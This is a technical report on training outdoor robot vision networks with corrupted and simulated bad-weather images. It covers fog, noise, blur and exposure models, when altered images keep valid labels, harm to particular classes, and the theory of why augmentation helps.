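# Training outdoor robot vision on corrupted and simulated bad-weather images: what it does for robustness

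## Images from outdoor robots and what degrades them

Outdoor robots, such as self-driving cars, drones and off-road vehicles, usually carry cameras, and an onboard neural network turns each image into a list of objects or a map of surfaces. The network learns to do this from many labelled photographs. Few of them show fog, low sun, rain or snow, and a network that does well on clear images often does much worse on degraded ones. A common remedy is data augmentation, in which engineers make copies of the training photographs look foggy, dark, noisy or blurred, keep the original labels, and train the network on these copies as well.

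A Tesla running the company's "Full Self-Driving" software is a robot of this kind, although a human driver has to supervise it. Tesla switched to cameras alone in 2021. In 2024 NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, opened an investigation after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, in one of which the car struck and killed a pedestrian. By 2 July 2026, when it wrote to Tesla (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026), NHTSA was investigating nine crashes. It is examining whether the software detects that its view has degraded and warns the driver in time. An earlier question for engineers is whether training on altered images can prepare the network to recognise what is on the road despite glare and fog. The answer depends largely on how closely altering a finished photograph can match what fog or glare does to light before the camera records it.

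### Tasks, scores and training

In object detection, the network draws a box around each object and gives it a class and a confidence score. In semantic segmentation, it gives every pixel a class, such as road, person or sky. The scores for both tasks use intersection over union (IoU), which is the area shared by the prediction and the ground truth, divided by the area that either covers. If a person fills 80 pixels and the network marks 80 pixels as person, 60 of them correctly, the union is 100 pixels and the IoU is 0.6. For segmentation, researchers compute the IoU of each class over the whole test set and average the results to get the mean IoU (mIoU). Traffic signs count as much as the road in this average, so a network cannot get a high mIoU by labelling only large, easy surfaces correctly.

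In detection, a predicted box counts as correct when its IoU with a real object's box passes a threshold, often 0.5. Precision is the share of the network's boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that it found. Keeping only the boxes the network is most confident about raises precision but lowers recall, so average precision (AP) averages precision over all levels of recall. Many papers also average AP over classes and call the result mAP. Some report it from 0 to 1 and others from 0 to 100, so a gain of 0.01 in one paper equals a gain of one point in another. The usual form of AP doesn't account for distance, so missing a pedestrian ten metres ahead lowers the score as much as missing one a hundred metres ahead.

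Bad weather causes a distribution shift, a difference between the images a network was trained on and those it processes in use. In *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions*, Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023) distinguish covariate shift, where the images look different, from label shift, where the classes occur in different proportions, and concept shift, where the relation between image and label changes. A corruption is a covariate shift because it degrades an image without changing what is in the scene. Mohamed and Huang (2026) point out in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* that fewer vehicles and pedestrians are out in real fog, so real fog usually causes a label shift too. Adding synthetic fog to clear-weather images doesn't reproduce that label shift, because the same vehicles and pedestrians remain in the scene.

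Augmentation adds one operation to the training loop. At each step, the network processes a batch of images, and the training program compares the outputs with the labels and adjusts the network's weights to reduce the error. With augmentation, the program first replaces an image x with an altered version c(x), usually choosing the alteration and its strength at random, and keeps the label y. Wang and colleagues define the robustness this should produce as the probability that the network's answer for c(x) is y, averaged over a set of corruptions. This definition assumes that the alteration is label-preserving, meaning that y is still the right answer for c(x). The method appeals mostly because it saves time and money. Mohamed and Huang describe collecting images of real fog as slow, expensive and dependent on unpredictable weather, whereas a program can alter a clear, already labelled photograph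 in a fraction of a second.

### From light to stored pixels

Light from the scene passes through the air and the lens and reaches the sensor for the length of the exposure. *Physics-based Noise Modeling for Extreme Low-light Photography* (2021) describes how photons free electrons in the sensor, which the electronics convert into a voltage and then a number. Software then adjusts brightness and colour and compresses the result. Every step can degrade the image, but an augmentation program normally has only the finished file to work from. A pixel filter is an alteration that uses only the pixel values in that file.

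Gamache, Fortin and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducible Evaluation of Camera Auto-Exposure Methods in the Field*, write the step from light to pixel value as

I(x) = f(Δt · V(x) · E(x))

where E is the light coming from the scene, V the darkening that the lens causes towards the corners, Δt the exposure time, and f the response curve of the camera. The curve is flat at both ends: above a certain amount of light every pixel is white, and below another every pixel is black. Between the ends, software can imitate a change of exposure very well. Gamache and colleagues applied the curve backwards to recover the light, multiplied by the ratio of the new exposure time to the old, and applied the curve forwards again. Their emulated images came within a root-mean-square error of 1.78% of real ones.

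However, their camera rig cycled through six exposure times, from 1 to 32 milliseconds, which gave them an advantage over augmentation programs. One photograph could not hold the whole range of brightness. A car coming out of a tunnel may meet a brightness change of more than 120 decibels within a second, a ratio of a million to one, while a 12-bit camera covers 72 decibels in theory, or about 4,000 to one. Sunlit snow among shaded trees leaves some pixels pure white and others pure black in the same image. A filter applied to a single photograph can overexpose a sky that the camera recorded properly, but darkening a sky that is already white only turns it grey, without restoring the clouds. A brightness filter also leaves out the part of glare caused by stray light reflecting inside the lens, which adds a veil or bright spots in places that depend on the sun's position. Contrast and colour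 are easier to simulate. In the filter I′ = a·I + b, b changes brightness and a changes contrast, and using a separate a for red, green and blue changes the tint.

Noise enters at the sensor. *Towards General Low-Light Raw Noise Synthesis and Modeling* (2023) splits it into a part that depends on the light and a part that does not. With S for the number of electrons that the light has freed, K for the gain (the amplification) and D for the raw reading, the formula is

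D = K · (S + N_dep) + N_indep

The light-dependent part, N_dep, is mostly shot noise, which arises because photons arrive at random. Their count follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its mean, so a pixel that collects 10,000 electrons fluctuates by 1% and one that collects 100 fluctuates by 10%. Gain multiplies the signal and the shot noise equally, so a dark image stays grainy after brightening. The light-independent part, N_indep, comes from the electronics. According to *Why Low-Light Cameras Go Color Blind* (2026), engineers commonly approximate its main component, read noise, with a Gaussian distribution and add terms for banding, where all pixels in a row share one error, and for the rounding of values to whole numbers.

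The simplest noise augmentation adds Gaussian noise of equal strength to every pixel of the finished image. This resembles read noise but doesn't reproduce how relative noise rises in the shadows. In *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation*, Kar, Yeo and colleagues approximate night images more closely by lowering the pixel values and then adding Poisson and Gaussian noise.

Instead of raising the gain in dim light, a camera can lengthen the exposure, and on a moving robot the price is motion blur. Blur spreads the light of each point over its neighbours. In its simple form it is a convolution,

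I(x) = Σ k(u) · J(x − u), summed over the offsets u

where J is the sharp image and the kernel k is a small table of weights that add up to 1. A kernel shaped like a disc gives defocus blur, and one shaped like a short line gives motion blur in the direction of the line. The formula applies the same kernel everywhere, and real scenes do not behave so. From a moving vehicle a nearby post streaks across the image while a distant hill hardly shifts, and a lens focused on the hill leaves the post soft. Kar and colleagues therefore work with the distance of each pixel. For defocus they cut the scene into layers by distance, blur each layer according to how far it lies from the plane of focus, and put the layers back together. For motion they turn the image into a cloud of points in space, move an imaginary camera through it, fill the gaps that open up behind objects, and combine the views. The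 extra computing is modest: a batch of 128 small images took 0.87 seconds with the layered defocus, against 0.54 seconds for the uniform kind. One inaccuracy remains in any blur made from a finished photograph. Real blur happens in the light, before the sensor adds its noise, whereas a filter smooths the noise along with the scene and gives an image that is soft and unnaturally clean.

Compression comes last, and a program can imitate it almost perfectly by running the same codec as the robot. JPEG and video codecs save space by discarding fine detail, which leaves blocky edges and smeared texture. Transmission errors damage whole patches of a frame. Kar and colleagues create video artefacts from a single photograph. They turn it into a short video along an imaginary camera path, compress the video with H.265 or corrupt some of its bits, and keep one frame.

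### Weather in the air, on the lens and on the ground

Weather degrades images through matter in the air, through drops and dirt on the lens, and through changes to the ground, and these have little in common physically. Fog belongs to the air. Its droplets scatter away part of the light that comes from the scene, and they scatter daylight into the camera from everywhere in between. The standard model, Koschmieder's law, adds the two effects:

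I(x) = J(x) · t(x) + A · (1 − t(x)), with t(x) = exp(−β · d(x))

I is the foggy image at pixel x, and J is the clear one. The transmission t is the share of the scene's light that reaches the camera. A is the atmospheric light, which is roughly the colour of the fog. The distance from the camera to whatever the pixel shows is d, and β measures how strongly the fog scatters light per metre.

Meteorological visibility is the distance at which the transmittance t falls to 5%, about 3/β, where β is the attenuation coefficient. Fog means visibility below one kilometre, so *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data* (2017), which introduced the widely used Foggy Cityscapes images, sets the threshold for fog at β = 2.996 × 10⁻³ per metre. At β = 0.01 per metre, visibility is 300 metres. A car 20 metres away then keeps 82% of its contrast, one at 100 metres keeps 37%, and one at 300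 metres keeps 5%.

Labels such as "heavy fog" mean different things in different studies. *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog* (2026) reports that Foggy Cityscapes uses β up to 0.02 with distances in metres, while other work uses values from 2 to 4 with distances on an arbitrary scale. The paper's own five levels run from 0.4 to 3.6. The numbers differ by a factor of a hundred or more, but the larger ones don't imply thicker fog. Labels also differ between studies that give visibility in metres. Heavy fog in *A paired synthetic construction-site image dataset for robust computer vision* (2026) has a visibility of 300 to 500 metres, while the densest Foggy Cityscapes setting corresponds to about 150 metres.

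A filter that adds the same grey to every pixel imitates fog poorly, because it fades the car in front as much as the hill behind. The fog equation needs the distance d for every pixel, which a photograph does not record. Researchers get it from stereo cameras, from lidar, or from a second network that estimates distance from one image, and errors in those distances cause errors in the simulated fog. Mohamed and Huang found that simulations which fill in distances from lidar often leave the far background clear, because the laser does not reach it, and that a badly chosen A tints the fog blue or green. *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data* adds that a single constant A is generally valid only by day. At night, headlamps and street lamps each light up the fog around them. Raindrops and snowflakes are larger than fog droplets, so the nearest ones leave separate streaks whose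 length depends on the exposure time, and only the distant ones merge into a haze that the equation describes.

Where t is very small, the realism of training images stops mattering. In an ordinary 8-bit image, a contrast of 100 grey levels shrinks to two levels at t = 0.02, which sensor noise easily hides. *Saranga* (2026) describes a palm-sized drone that used ultrasound to fly among obstacles in machine-made fog that cut camera visibility to under 0.75 metres. If that figure is visibility in the meteorological sense, less than a thousandth of the light from an obstacle two metres away gets through, and no training can teach a network to use information that is missing from the image.

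Lidar and radar degrade differently from cameras. Fog weakens and scatters laser pulses, so lidar detects false objects and distorts the shapes of real ones. Radar's longer waves pass through fog with little loss. This report covers augmented camera images, so its evidence does not apply to lidar or radar.

Drops, frost and dirt on the lens are always the same tiny distance from the sensor, so a filter can imitate them without depth data. Sets of synthetic corruptions include frost and spatter overlaid on the photograph. These overlays are still approximate, since a real drop is out of focus and bends the scene behind it, and mud hides the scene altogether. Engineers can also clear the lens mechanically. NHTSA limits "reduced visibility" to conditions that the vehicle cannot clear, and notes that wipers may deal with general rain and exposure compensation with light shining into the camera.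 Futurism's *Tesla Cybercab Spotted Dripping Liquid* describes a salt-covered prototype of Tesla's robotaxi with a washer for its rear camera.

A pixel filter cannot imitate the way rain and snow change the ground. A wet road is darker and reflects headlamps and sky, so its appearance depends on what is around it. Snow cover replaces surfaces with new ones. For *FoMo*, Boxan, Jeanson and colleagues (2026) drove a ground robot along the same routes in a Quebec forest over a year in which snow lay more than a metre deep in the open and roadside snowbanks often rose above three metres. Lidar measures shape, so their lidar results help show whether snow changes more than appearance. After a November storm with 40 centimetres of fresh snow, a lidar method that located the robot in maps from other seasons did about as well as usual. With maps or runs from January and March, its position error rose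 as high as 46.5% of the distance travelled. Boxan and colleagues attribute this to the snowbanks, which had changed the shape of the place. Imitating that in a summer photograph means inventing new surfaces and deciding where they go, and once they cover the kerb and the lane markings, the old labels for those pixels may be wrong.

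## When an altered image keeps its label

When snow covers a kerb, anyone looking at the picture can tell that the old label is doubtful. The same problem is harder to notice with other alterations. A program that adds fog to a street photograph also hides some of the cars, and unless an engineer corrects the labels, the network is trained to find cars that are no longer visible.

The assumption behind augmentation has an exact form. Write P(y | x) for the probability that label y is right, given everything visible in image x. An alteration c is label-preserving if

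P(y | c(x)) = P(y | x)

for every label and every image on which the program uses it. This is stricter than it looks. Suppose a sharp photograph makes it 99% certain that a shape is a car, and after heavy blurring the figure is 60%, with 30% for a van. "Car" is still the best single answer, and it is still true of the scene, but the blurred image supports it much less. Training with the unchanged label pushes the network to be as sure of the blurred shape as of the sharp one.

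Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun (2022) prove in *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* that if some altered images keep labels that are no longer correct, a network large enough to fit every altered training image must end up different from an ideal function that labels any image correctly. Longer training can't remove this error, because the network has learned the wrong labels perfectly.

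An alteration that works only from the image and random numbers can preserve or destroy information about the label, but it can't add any. Formally, I(y; c(x)) ≤ I(y; x), where x is the image, y is its label, c(x) is the altered image, and I measures how much an image reveals about its label on average. The two sides are equal exactly when the alteration is label-preserving, so judging a doubtful case means estimating how much evidence of the label is left.

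### Reasons for keeping the label

One justification is symmetry: a cat that moves slightly to the left of the frame is still a cat. Chen, Dobriban and Lee (2019), in *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation*, turn this into mathematics with a group of transformations. In a group, any two members in succession make another member, and every member has an inverse that undoes it. Rotations are an example. The condition is

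gX ≈ X in distribution, for every g in the group

where X stands for an image together with its label. Rotated birds, in other words, have to be about as common as upright ones and carry the label "bird" as often. If the match is exact, averaging over all the transformed versions of each example lowers the variance of the result, so that it depends less on which photographs happened to be in the training set. If the match is only approximate, the averaging still lowers the variance but adds bias, and Chen and colleagues warn that augmentation may then not help at all.

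Fog fits this account badly. Applying fog twice produces another fog, whose β is the sum of the two, but the fog can't be undone once noise and rounding have erased the faint differences. Fog also fails the requirement about frequency, as engineers add it to make up for the rarity of foggy photographs in the training set. *The geometry of invariant learning* (2026) distinguishes an invariant function, which gives the same output for every version of an image, from an invariant distribution, which makes every version equally likely. Weather augmentation needs only the invariant function. Chen and colleagues set added noise apart from their theory because it cannot leave a distribution exactly unchanged, and their proofs don't carry over to fog either.

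A looser justification needs no group. Ordinary training counts a network's errors only on the training images themselves. Chapelle, Weston and colleagues (2000), in *Vicinal Risk Minimization*, spread each training image xᵢ over a neighbourhood of similar images and minimise the average error there:

R(f) = (1/n) Σᵢ ∫ L(f(x), yᵢ) dPᵢ(x)

Here n is the number of training images, L is the error, and Pᵢ describes which images count as neighbours of xᵢ and how much weight each gets. Every image in the neighbourhood keeps the label yᵢ. Augmenting xᵢ with random strengths is a way to sample from Pᵢ. The neighbourhood can extend far in directions that don't change the class, such as small shifts of a handwritten letter, but should stay narrow in others.

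The formula assumes that the label holds throughout the neighbourhood, so the result depends on how wide the neighbourhood is. Chapelle and colleagues got lower error by setting the width separately for each example. On a breast-cancer dataset with only ten training examples, individual widths gave an error of 9.6%, against 10.8% for the best common width. With 80 examples, the errors were 3.7% and 3.9%. They set each width from the distance to the nearest other examples, so the experiment supports individual limits in general but doesn't show how much fog can be added to a particular photograph before its label stops being correct.

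The usual justification for keeping a label is that a person can still recognise the object in the altered image. This test is sensible as long as the person sees only the altered image, since someone who has just seen the clear original will find a car in the fog because they know where to look. The test also only approximates what a network can recognise, because a network may need more or less contrast than a person does.

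### A street with 100 metres of visibility

At a visibility of 100 metres, β is about 3/100, or 0.03 per metre. The table shows the fog equation's results for an object that differs from its background by 50 grey levels in the clear photograph.

| Distance | Transmission | Grey levels left of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 0.55 | 27 |
| 100 m | 0.05 | 2.5 |
| 150 m | 0.011 | 0.6 |

At 20 metres, the foggy image clearly supports the label "car". At 100 metres the label is doubtful, and at 150 metres it is a guess, because the car and the fog differ in brightness by less than one step of an 8-bit image. A car that far away may still cover a few hundred pixels, and averaging over them might reveal a patch slightly darker than the fog, but it would probably not show whether the patch is a car, a van or a bush.

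The fog equation alone loses no information, since anyone who knows the fog's colour and the transmission can solve it for the clear image. Information is lost when noise and rounding hide the small differences that remain, and noise hides less in simulated fog than in real fog. As with simulated blur, the program alters the photograph's noise along with the scene, so two grey levels of noise shrink to 0.1 at a distance of 100 metres. In real fog the noise stays at two levels, while the contrast is only 2.5. The distant car is therefore easier to find in the simulated image than in a real one with the same visibility. If the program also keeps fractional pixel values instead of rounding them, the network can even use the contrast of 0.6 of a level that remains at 150 metres. The original label is then valid for the simulated image although it would be invalid for the real one, and the network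 may learn to rely on differences that an ordinary camera doesn't record.

### Different tasks, different answers

Whether a foggy image's label is still valid depends on the task. A network can classify the whole image as a street from the nearest 20 metres. A detector has to place a box round a pedestrian 100 metres away, who covers few pixels and has 5% of the original contrast left. In semantic segmentation, the same image has valid labels in the foreground and invalid ones in the distance.

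Depth estimation is an unusual case because fog hides the texture of distant surfaces but also gives a clue to how far away they are, since haze thickens with distance. A simulator that uses lidar or stereo distances to add haze may therefore put information into the foggy copy that the clear photograph lacked. This is consistent with the rule that altering an image adds no information, because the extra information comes from the measured distances.

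For a steering network, the label is what a human driver did. A mirrored image of a street is still usable, but the steering angle has to change sign. If fog is added, the driver's choice of lane is still good, but the speed is probably too high because the driver chose it on a clear day. Changing the colours doesn't affect a box drawn round a traffic light, but it can make the label "red" wrong.

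Snow cover can change the correct label of the ground. Mortimer and Maehlisch (2025), in *Diffusion-Based Image Augmentation for Semantic Segmentation in Outdoor Robotics*, work with off-road photographs from all four seasons, in which snow makes up only 2.3% of labelled pixels. Their program picks some ground surfaces in a photograph, has an image generator paint snow over them, and relabels those pixels as "snow". Another network discards pictures in which the generator has also added people or other obstacles. The paper describes a concept and has no measurements of whether the method improves a robot's vision.

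The opposite convention is just as defensible. *ACDC* (Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool, 2021) contains 4,006 driving photographs taken in fog, rain, snow and at night, each with a clear-weather photograph of the same place. It has no class for snow, and a snow-covered road is still labelled "road". A car that must stay on the road needs this label, but "snow" may be more useful for an off-road vehicle that could lose grip. Networks trained on clear-weather photographs performed badly under this convention. On ACDC's snowy images, five of them reached an IoU between 0 and 4.1 for "terrain", the class for grass and similar ground, compared with 25 to 43 in rain. A network trained on ACDC's own snowy images reached 47, so the label can be partly learned, presumably from the surroundings as well as the surface.

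### Harm to particular classes

The best evidence of what happens when labels stop fitting comes from random cropping of everyday photographs, which cuts out a random part of each photograph, enlarges it and keeps the label. In the strongest common setting, the part may be as small as 8% of the photograph's area. Balestriero and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a widely used network, on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet with crops of increasing strength, repeating each setting 20 times. Average accuracy rose, but accuracy on "barn spider" fell from 68% to 46% and on "academic gown" from 62% to 40%. When they reused the network to recognise plants and animals, accuracy on one species fell from 70% to 30% with stronger cropping in the earlier training. Engineers often build a robot's vision on a network that somebody else has trained with random cropping.

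Balestriero and colleagues tested where labels stop fitting by showing ever smaller crops to six networks already trained on ImageNet. Averaged over all classes, accuracy fell only when less than about 30% of the image remained. The networks could still recognise some classes at 8%, but accuracy on others began to fall at around 50%. Erasing patches and changing colours gave the same pattern. These failures don't prove that the information is gone, since a better network might find it, but the same classes lost accuracy in all six.

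Labels that no longer match their images can't be the whole explanation, though. Weight decay, which penalises large weights and doesn't alter images, also lowered the accuracy of some classes. The harm also varies by network. At 95% confidence, cropping did not improve 4.5% of classes in ResNet-50, compared with 1.0% in a small vision transformer and 0.1% in ConvNeXt-Tiny, both newer designs.

Part of the measured harm also came from the test labels. In *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024) scored the same kind of network with better labels, which allow several right answers for one photograph. The 50 worst-affected classes lost 5% accuracy on average under the old labels but 1% under the new ones. For "barn spider", the strongest cropping worked best. Some classes got worse under both sets of labels, and Kirichenko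 and colleagues trace this to overlap between classes. For example, a tight crop of a car may show only a wheel. If the crop keeps the label "car", the network learns to answer "car" for photographs of wheels, and accuracy on the class "wheel" drops. Among the most affected classes, 53% of the confusions were between similar objects, such as a frying pan and a wok, and 10% were between unrelated ones, such as a bath towel and a pillow.

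This mechanism explains why Balestriero and colleagues did not help the harmed classes by exempting them from cropping. By the overlap account, the exemption applied to the wrong class, because the crops that damage accuracy on "wheel" are crops of cars. Kirichenko and colleagues instead weakened the cropping for the 50 classes that the network had begun to predict too often. Accuracy on the harmed classes rose from 53.9% to 56.3%, while the overall average fell by 0.1 points. Mild cropping for every class raised accuracy on the harmed classes to 59.1% but lowered the average by two points. The targeted method therefore achieved a little under half of the gain from mild cropping, with a much smaller loss in average accuracy. *Understanding and Reducing the Class-Dependent Effects of Data Augmentation* (2024) takes a different approach, treating training as a game between two players, and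 reports a smaller spread of accuracy between classes on five datasets.

Fog should cause the same kind of overlap, because distant trees, buildings and sky all fade to the same grey but keep different labels. On ACDC's photographs of real fog, a network trained on Foggy Cityscapes scored higher on road than one trained on clear-weather images (an IoU of 72.3 against 64.4), but lower on vegetation (58.0 against 71.1) and sky (77.9 against 93.9). Overlap could explain the lower scores, since vegetation and sky are often far away, but the evidence is weak, as the two networks may differ in more than their training images. The results also show how an average over classes can hide large changes in both directions.

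### Limits, masks and softer labels

The simplest remedy is to limit the severity. Suppose an object must keep at least 5 of its 50 grey levels. The transmission must then be at least 0.1, so β times the distance can be at most 2.3. For labels up to 100 metres away, β has to stay below 0.023, which corresponds to a visibility of about 130 metres. The drawback is that the network never trains on thicker fog, even though the labels of nearby objects would still be valid there.

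Masking avoids this by keeping the thick fog in the image but leaving objects or pixels with too little contrast out of the error calculation. A fog simulator already has the distance of every pixel, so making the mask takes almost no extra computation. For a detector, the program has to ignore the area around an invisible car, not just delete the car's box. If it only deletes the box, the area counts as background, and the network learns to report an empty road. Whether this is worse than keeping the box depends on the robot, but it seems more dangerous for a car.

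A threshold is crude, because evidence fades gradually. Soft labels follow it more closely. The program replaces the label y by

ỹ = w · y + (1 − w) · q

where q holds the usual frequency of each class and w falls from 1 to 0 as the object fades. At w = 0.6, a faint car carries the label "60% car", with the rest spread over the classes in their usual proportions. Someone has to choose how fast w falls, and a poor choice makes the network too timid or too sure. Balestriero and colleagues point to an existing technique of this type, MixUp, which blends two photographs and blends their labels too. Blended labels are no cure for uneven harm, however: *The Effects of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (2023) extends their finding to methods that mix images.

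Kirichenko and colleagues recommend training another network with milder augmentation and comparing how often each network misses each class and how often it reports that class wrongly. This check needs no new labels. For a detector, it would show, for example, whether fog training has made the network miss more pedestrians while the average AP went up.

People can also check the images directly, and ACDC is a thorough example. Annotators first labelled each bad-weather photograph from that image alone and left blank every pixel they couldn't identify with certainty. They then used the clear-weather photograph of the same place and the surrounding video to fill in what they could and correct mistakes. A mask records every pixel whose label changed between the two rounds. Pixels that were still unclear after both rounds stayed unlabelled, and Sakaridis and colleagues don't use them for training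 or scoring. The work took 3.3 hours per image.

The result is a direct measurement of how often people cannot tell what a pixel shows in real bad weather. Annotators could label about 85% of the pixels from the photograph alone, and half of the remaining 15% with the extra help. Sakaridis and colleagues deliberately chose stretches of intense fog, rain, snow and darkness, so the share of unclear pixels would be lower in ordinary bad weather. An augmentation program that imitates conditions this severe and keeps every label treats the labels of unclear pixels as certain.

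### Guessing from context

A label may still be valid when the object can no longer be seen, because the surroundings are also evidence. Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023) make this case in *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, using photographs from automatic wildlife cameras. The animal is often blurred or hidden, and the habitat then helps to identify the species. Wild elephants, for example, do not live in Guatemala's forests. The researchers pasted animals onto new backgrounds taken only from cameras that had also recorded the same species, which varied the details of the background but roughly kept the habitat. On cameras absent from the training set, this raised the score from a previous best of 33.3% to 36.5%. Augmentations meant to remove every trace of the location did worse.

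A road offers similar clues. A faint grey patch between two lane markings is more likely to be a car than a bush, and a network that has learned this is more useful than one that hasn't. A network trained on hard labels can also learn to be uncertain. If many patches in the training set look the same and 30% of them are labelled "car", the usual training error is lowest when the network gives "car" a probability of 30%, which is what the definition of label preservation requires.

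In practice, networks may not end up so well calibrated. A large network can memorise its training photographs. The parked van and shop front in the foreground identify the street even in thick fog, and the network has also trained on the clear copy, so it can output "car" at the right spot without any evidence from the patch. This memorisation gives the zero training error in the proof by Balestriero and colleagues, but it doesn't help on a new street. The 30% figure is also for clear days, and the label shift in real fog can make it wrong. The most serious problem is that context favours whatever is usual, so it can help the network detect a car in its lane but make it miss a person walking on a motorway, whom the robot most needs to detect.

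ACDC gives some evidence on how well a network's confidence matches what is visible. Sakaridis and colleagues devised a score that rewards low confidence on the pixels in the mask and high confidence elsewhere. DeepLabv3+, a standard segmentation network, scored 67.8 with its own confidence values, which was lower than the 70.0 it got when they treated it as fully confident everywhere. With perfect knowledge of the mask, it would have scored 73.3. The score does not show whether the network was too sure of hidden pixels or too unsure of clear ones. The gap to perfect knowledge was widest at night, at 59.1 against 67.1.

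This is a reason for augmentation to keep context in the image and remove false certainty from the label. Soft labels do both, and masks at least avoid rewarding the network for a confident guess. The robot's path-planning software can respond to an output of "30% car" by slowing down or warning the driver, but an output of "99% road" gives it no reason to do either.

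## Theory of when training on altered images helps

Training on altered images can make a model worse even when every altered image keeps a correct label. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) proves this with a small example. The model multiplies three inputs by three weights and adds up the results. Suppose the true weights are (1, 0, 1), and the only training example has inputs (0, 0, 1) and therefore the label 1. Many sets of weights fit this example, and the training method picks the one with the smallest sum of squares, (0, 0, 1).

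Adding a second example with inputs (1, 1, 0) and its correct label, 1, changes the smallest weights that fit the data to (0.5, 0.5, 1). The first weight moves closer to its true value, but the second moves further away, because the examples don't show which of the first two inputs matters. If the inputs vary independently around zero with variances v₁, v₂ and v₃, the average squared error on new data changes from v₁ to (v₁ + v₂)/4, so the extra example raises the error whenever v₂ is more than three times v₁.

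Large networks also have many more weights than they need to fit their training images. Raghunathan and colleagues list conditions under which adding correctly labelled examples does not reduce accuracy. One is that the examples together cover every direction in which the inputs can vary, and a set of street photographs falls far short of that. Their remedy, robust self-training, also trains the augmented model to match a normally trained model's predictions on unlabelled images, which provably prevents the loss of accuracy in the linear model. So if a network becomes less accurate on clear images after fog training, the possible causes include too few training images as well as wrong labels.

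### Noise as a smoothness penalty

The oldest theory of augmentation concerns random noise. In the 1990s, researchers already knew that training with noisy inputs acts like adding a penalty to the training error. The penalty they had derived contained second derivatives and could fall without limit, so minimising it directly was risky. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, reduced it to a form that is never negative and needs only first derivatives. If the error is half the squared difference between output and label, and the noise is Gaussian with a small standard deviation σ, training with noise minimises, on average,

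error on the clean images + (σ²/2) · Σᵢ ‖∇f(xᵢ)‖²

where f(xᵢ) is the network's output for image i, and the gradient ∇f measures how fast that output changes when the pixel values change. Noise training therefore favours networks whose outputs barely react to small changes. As Bishop points out, engineers can also minimise the penalty directly and skip the noise.

*Staying on the Manifold* (Jacobsen, Gegenfurtner and Arvanitidis, 2025) expands the error for a noisy image in powers of the noise. The first-order term averages to zero because the noise is positive as often as negative. The second-order term leaves the squared gradient and a remainder that vanishes once the network fits its training labels. *On the Inherent Regularization Effects of Noise Injection During Training* (Dhifallah and Lu, 2021) derives a similar result for a simplified network with random features. As the number of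 noisy copies grows without limit, training with Gaussian noise becomes equivalent to adding a weighted penalty on large weights.

The penalty applies only close to the clear photograph, and a foggy version is far away. For an image with a million pixel values and noise with a standard deviation of 5 grey levels, the noisy copy lies about 5,000 from the original (5 times the square root of a million). This distance is spread over a million directions, so the copy typically moves by only about 5 in any one of them. Fog that shifts every pixel by 50 grey levels moves the image by 50,000 in a single direction, about ten thousand times as far as the noise typically moves it in that direction. The penalty therefore doesn't prevent a network that responds smoothly near the clear image from failing further along that direction.

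Jacobsen and colleagues also object that realistic images fill only a thin, curved surface within the space of all possible pixel values, and random noise almost always moves an image off that surface, towards images that no camera is likely to take. They propose noise that moves along the surface instead, but they tested it on geometric shapes such as spheres and rolled-up sheets, not on photographs. Simulated fog is closer to this idea, since it moves an image towards others that a camera could record.

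### Which features to randomise

Gao and colleagues, who pasted animals from wildlife-camera images onto new backgrounds, also proposed a theory of what an augmentation should change. They group images into domains by source, such as one camera or one hospital. They sort image features by whether they vary between domains and whether they help predict the label in every domain.

| Feature | Varies between domains | Predicts the label | Wildlife camera | Snowy road |
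|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | no | yes | the animal | the shape of a car |
| Noise | no | no | which way the animal faces | which way the car faces |
| Informative setting | yes | yes | savanna or forest | wheel tracks, snowbanks |
| Spurious setting | yes | no | number of trees in view | tint of the snow |

The snowy-road column applies the scheme to an example that is not in the paper. Generic augmentations, such as mirroring, randomise only the noise features. Domain-invariant augmentations try to randomise everything that varies between domains, informative or not. Targeted augmentations randomise the spurious setting and leave the informative one unchanged.

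To compare the three, Gao and colleagues use a linear model in which the label is

y = β_obj · x_obj + β_inf · μ_inf + ε

Here x_obj holds the object features, μ_inf is the domain's informative setting, the β's are fixed weights, and ε is random error. Each domain also has a spurious setting μ_spu, which has no effect on the label. Both settings vary between domains with variance τ². Within a domain, the settings shown in individual images vary around the domain's true values with variance σ². The ratio γ² = τ²/σ² is above 1, so images from one domain resemble each other more than they resemble images from other domains.

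The difficulty comes from having few domains. With one camera in a savanna with two trees in view and another in a forest with three, the number of trees predicts the species as well as the habitat does. A million more photographs from the same two cameras would not reveal the coincidence, but a third camera might. The theorems therefore assume unlimited images per domain and a limited number of domains, D. Let p be the number of features that vary between domains, and let C = τ²γ²‖β_inf‖²/(1 + γ²). The expected error on new domains, in excess of the best achievable error, is then:

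- at least C · (1 − D/p) with no augmentation or a generic one, as long as D is smaller than p
- exactly C with domain-invariant augmentation, however many domains there are
- at most C times a quantity that shrinks roughly as (log D)/D with targeted augmentation, once D is large enough

Generic augmentation makes no difference here because a model with unlimited images already ignores the noise features. Domain-invariant augmentation removes the informative setting, and extra domains can't restore it. Targeted augmentation gives the spurious features a weight of zero, which leaves fewer weights to estimate from the same number of domains. Gao and colleagues used 5 informative features, 500 spurious ones and γ² = 10 in their simulations. For those values and 250 training domains, the formulas give an excess error of at least 0.50 C without augmentation and at most about 0.03 C with targeted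 augmentation.

The ranking is less clear when there are few images. In a simulation, generic augmentation made no difference to the error on new domains with 100,000 images, but lowered it with 5,000 because it stopped the model from memorising individual images by their noise features. Domain-invariant augmentation also beat no augmentation when there were few images and few domains.

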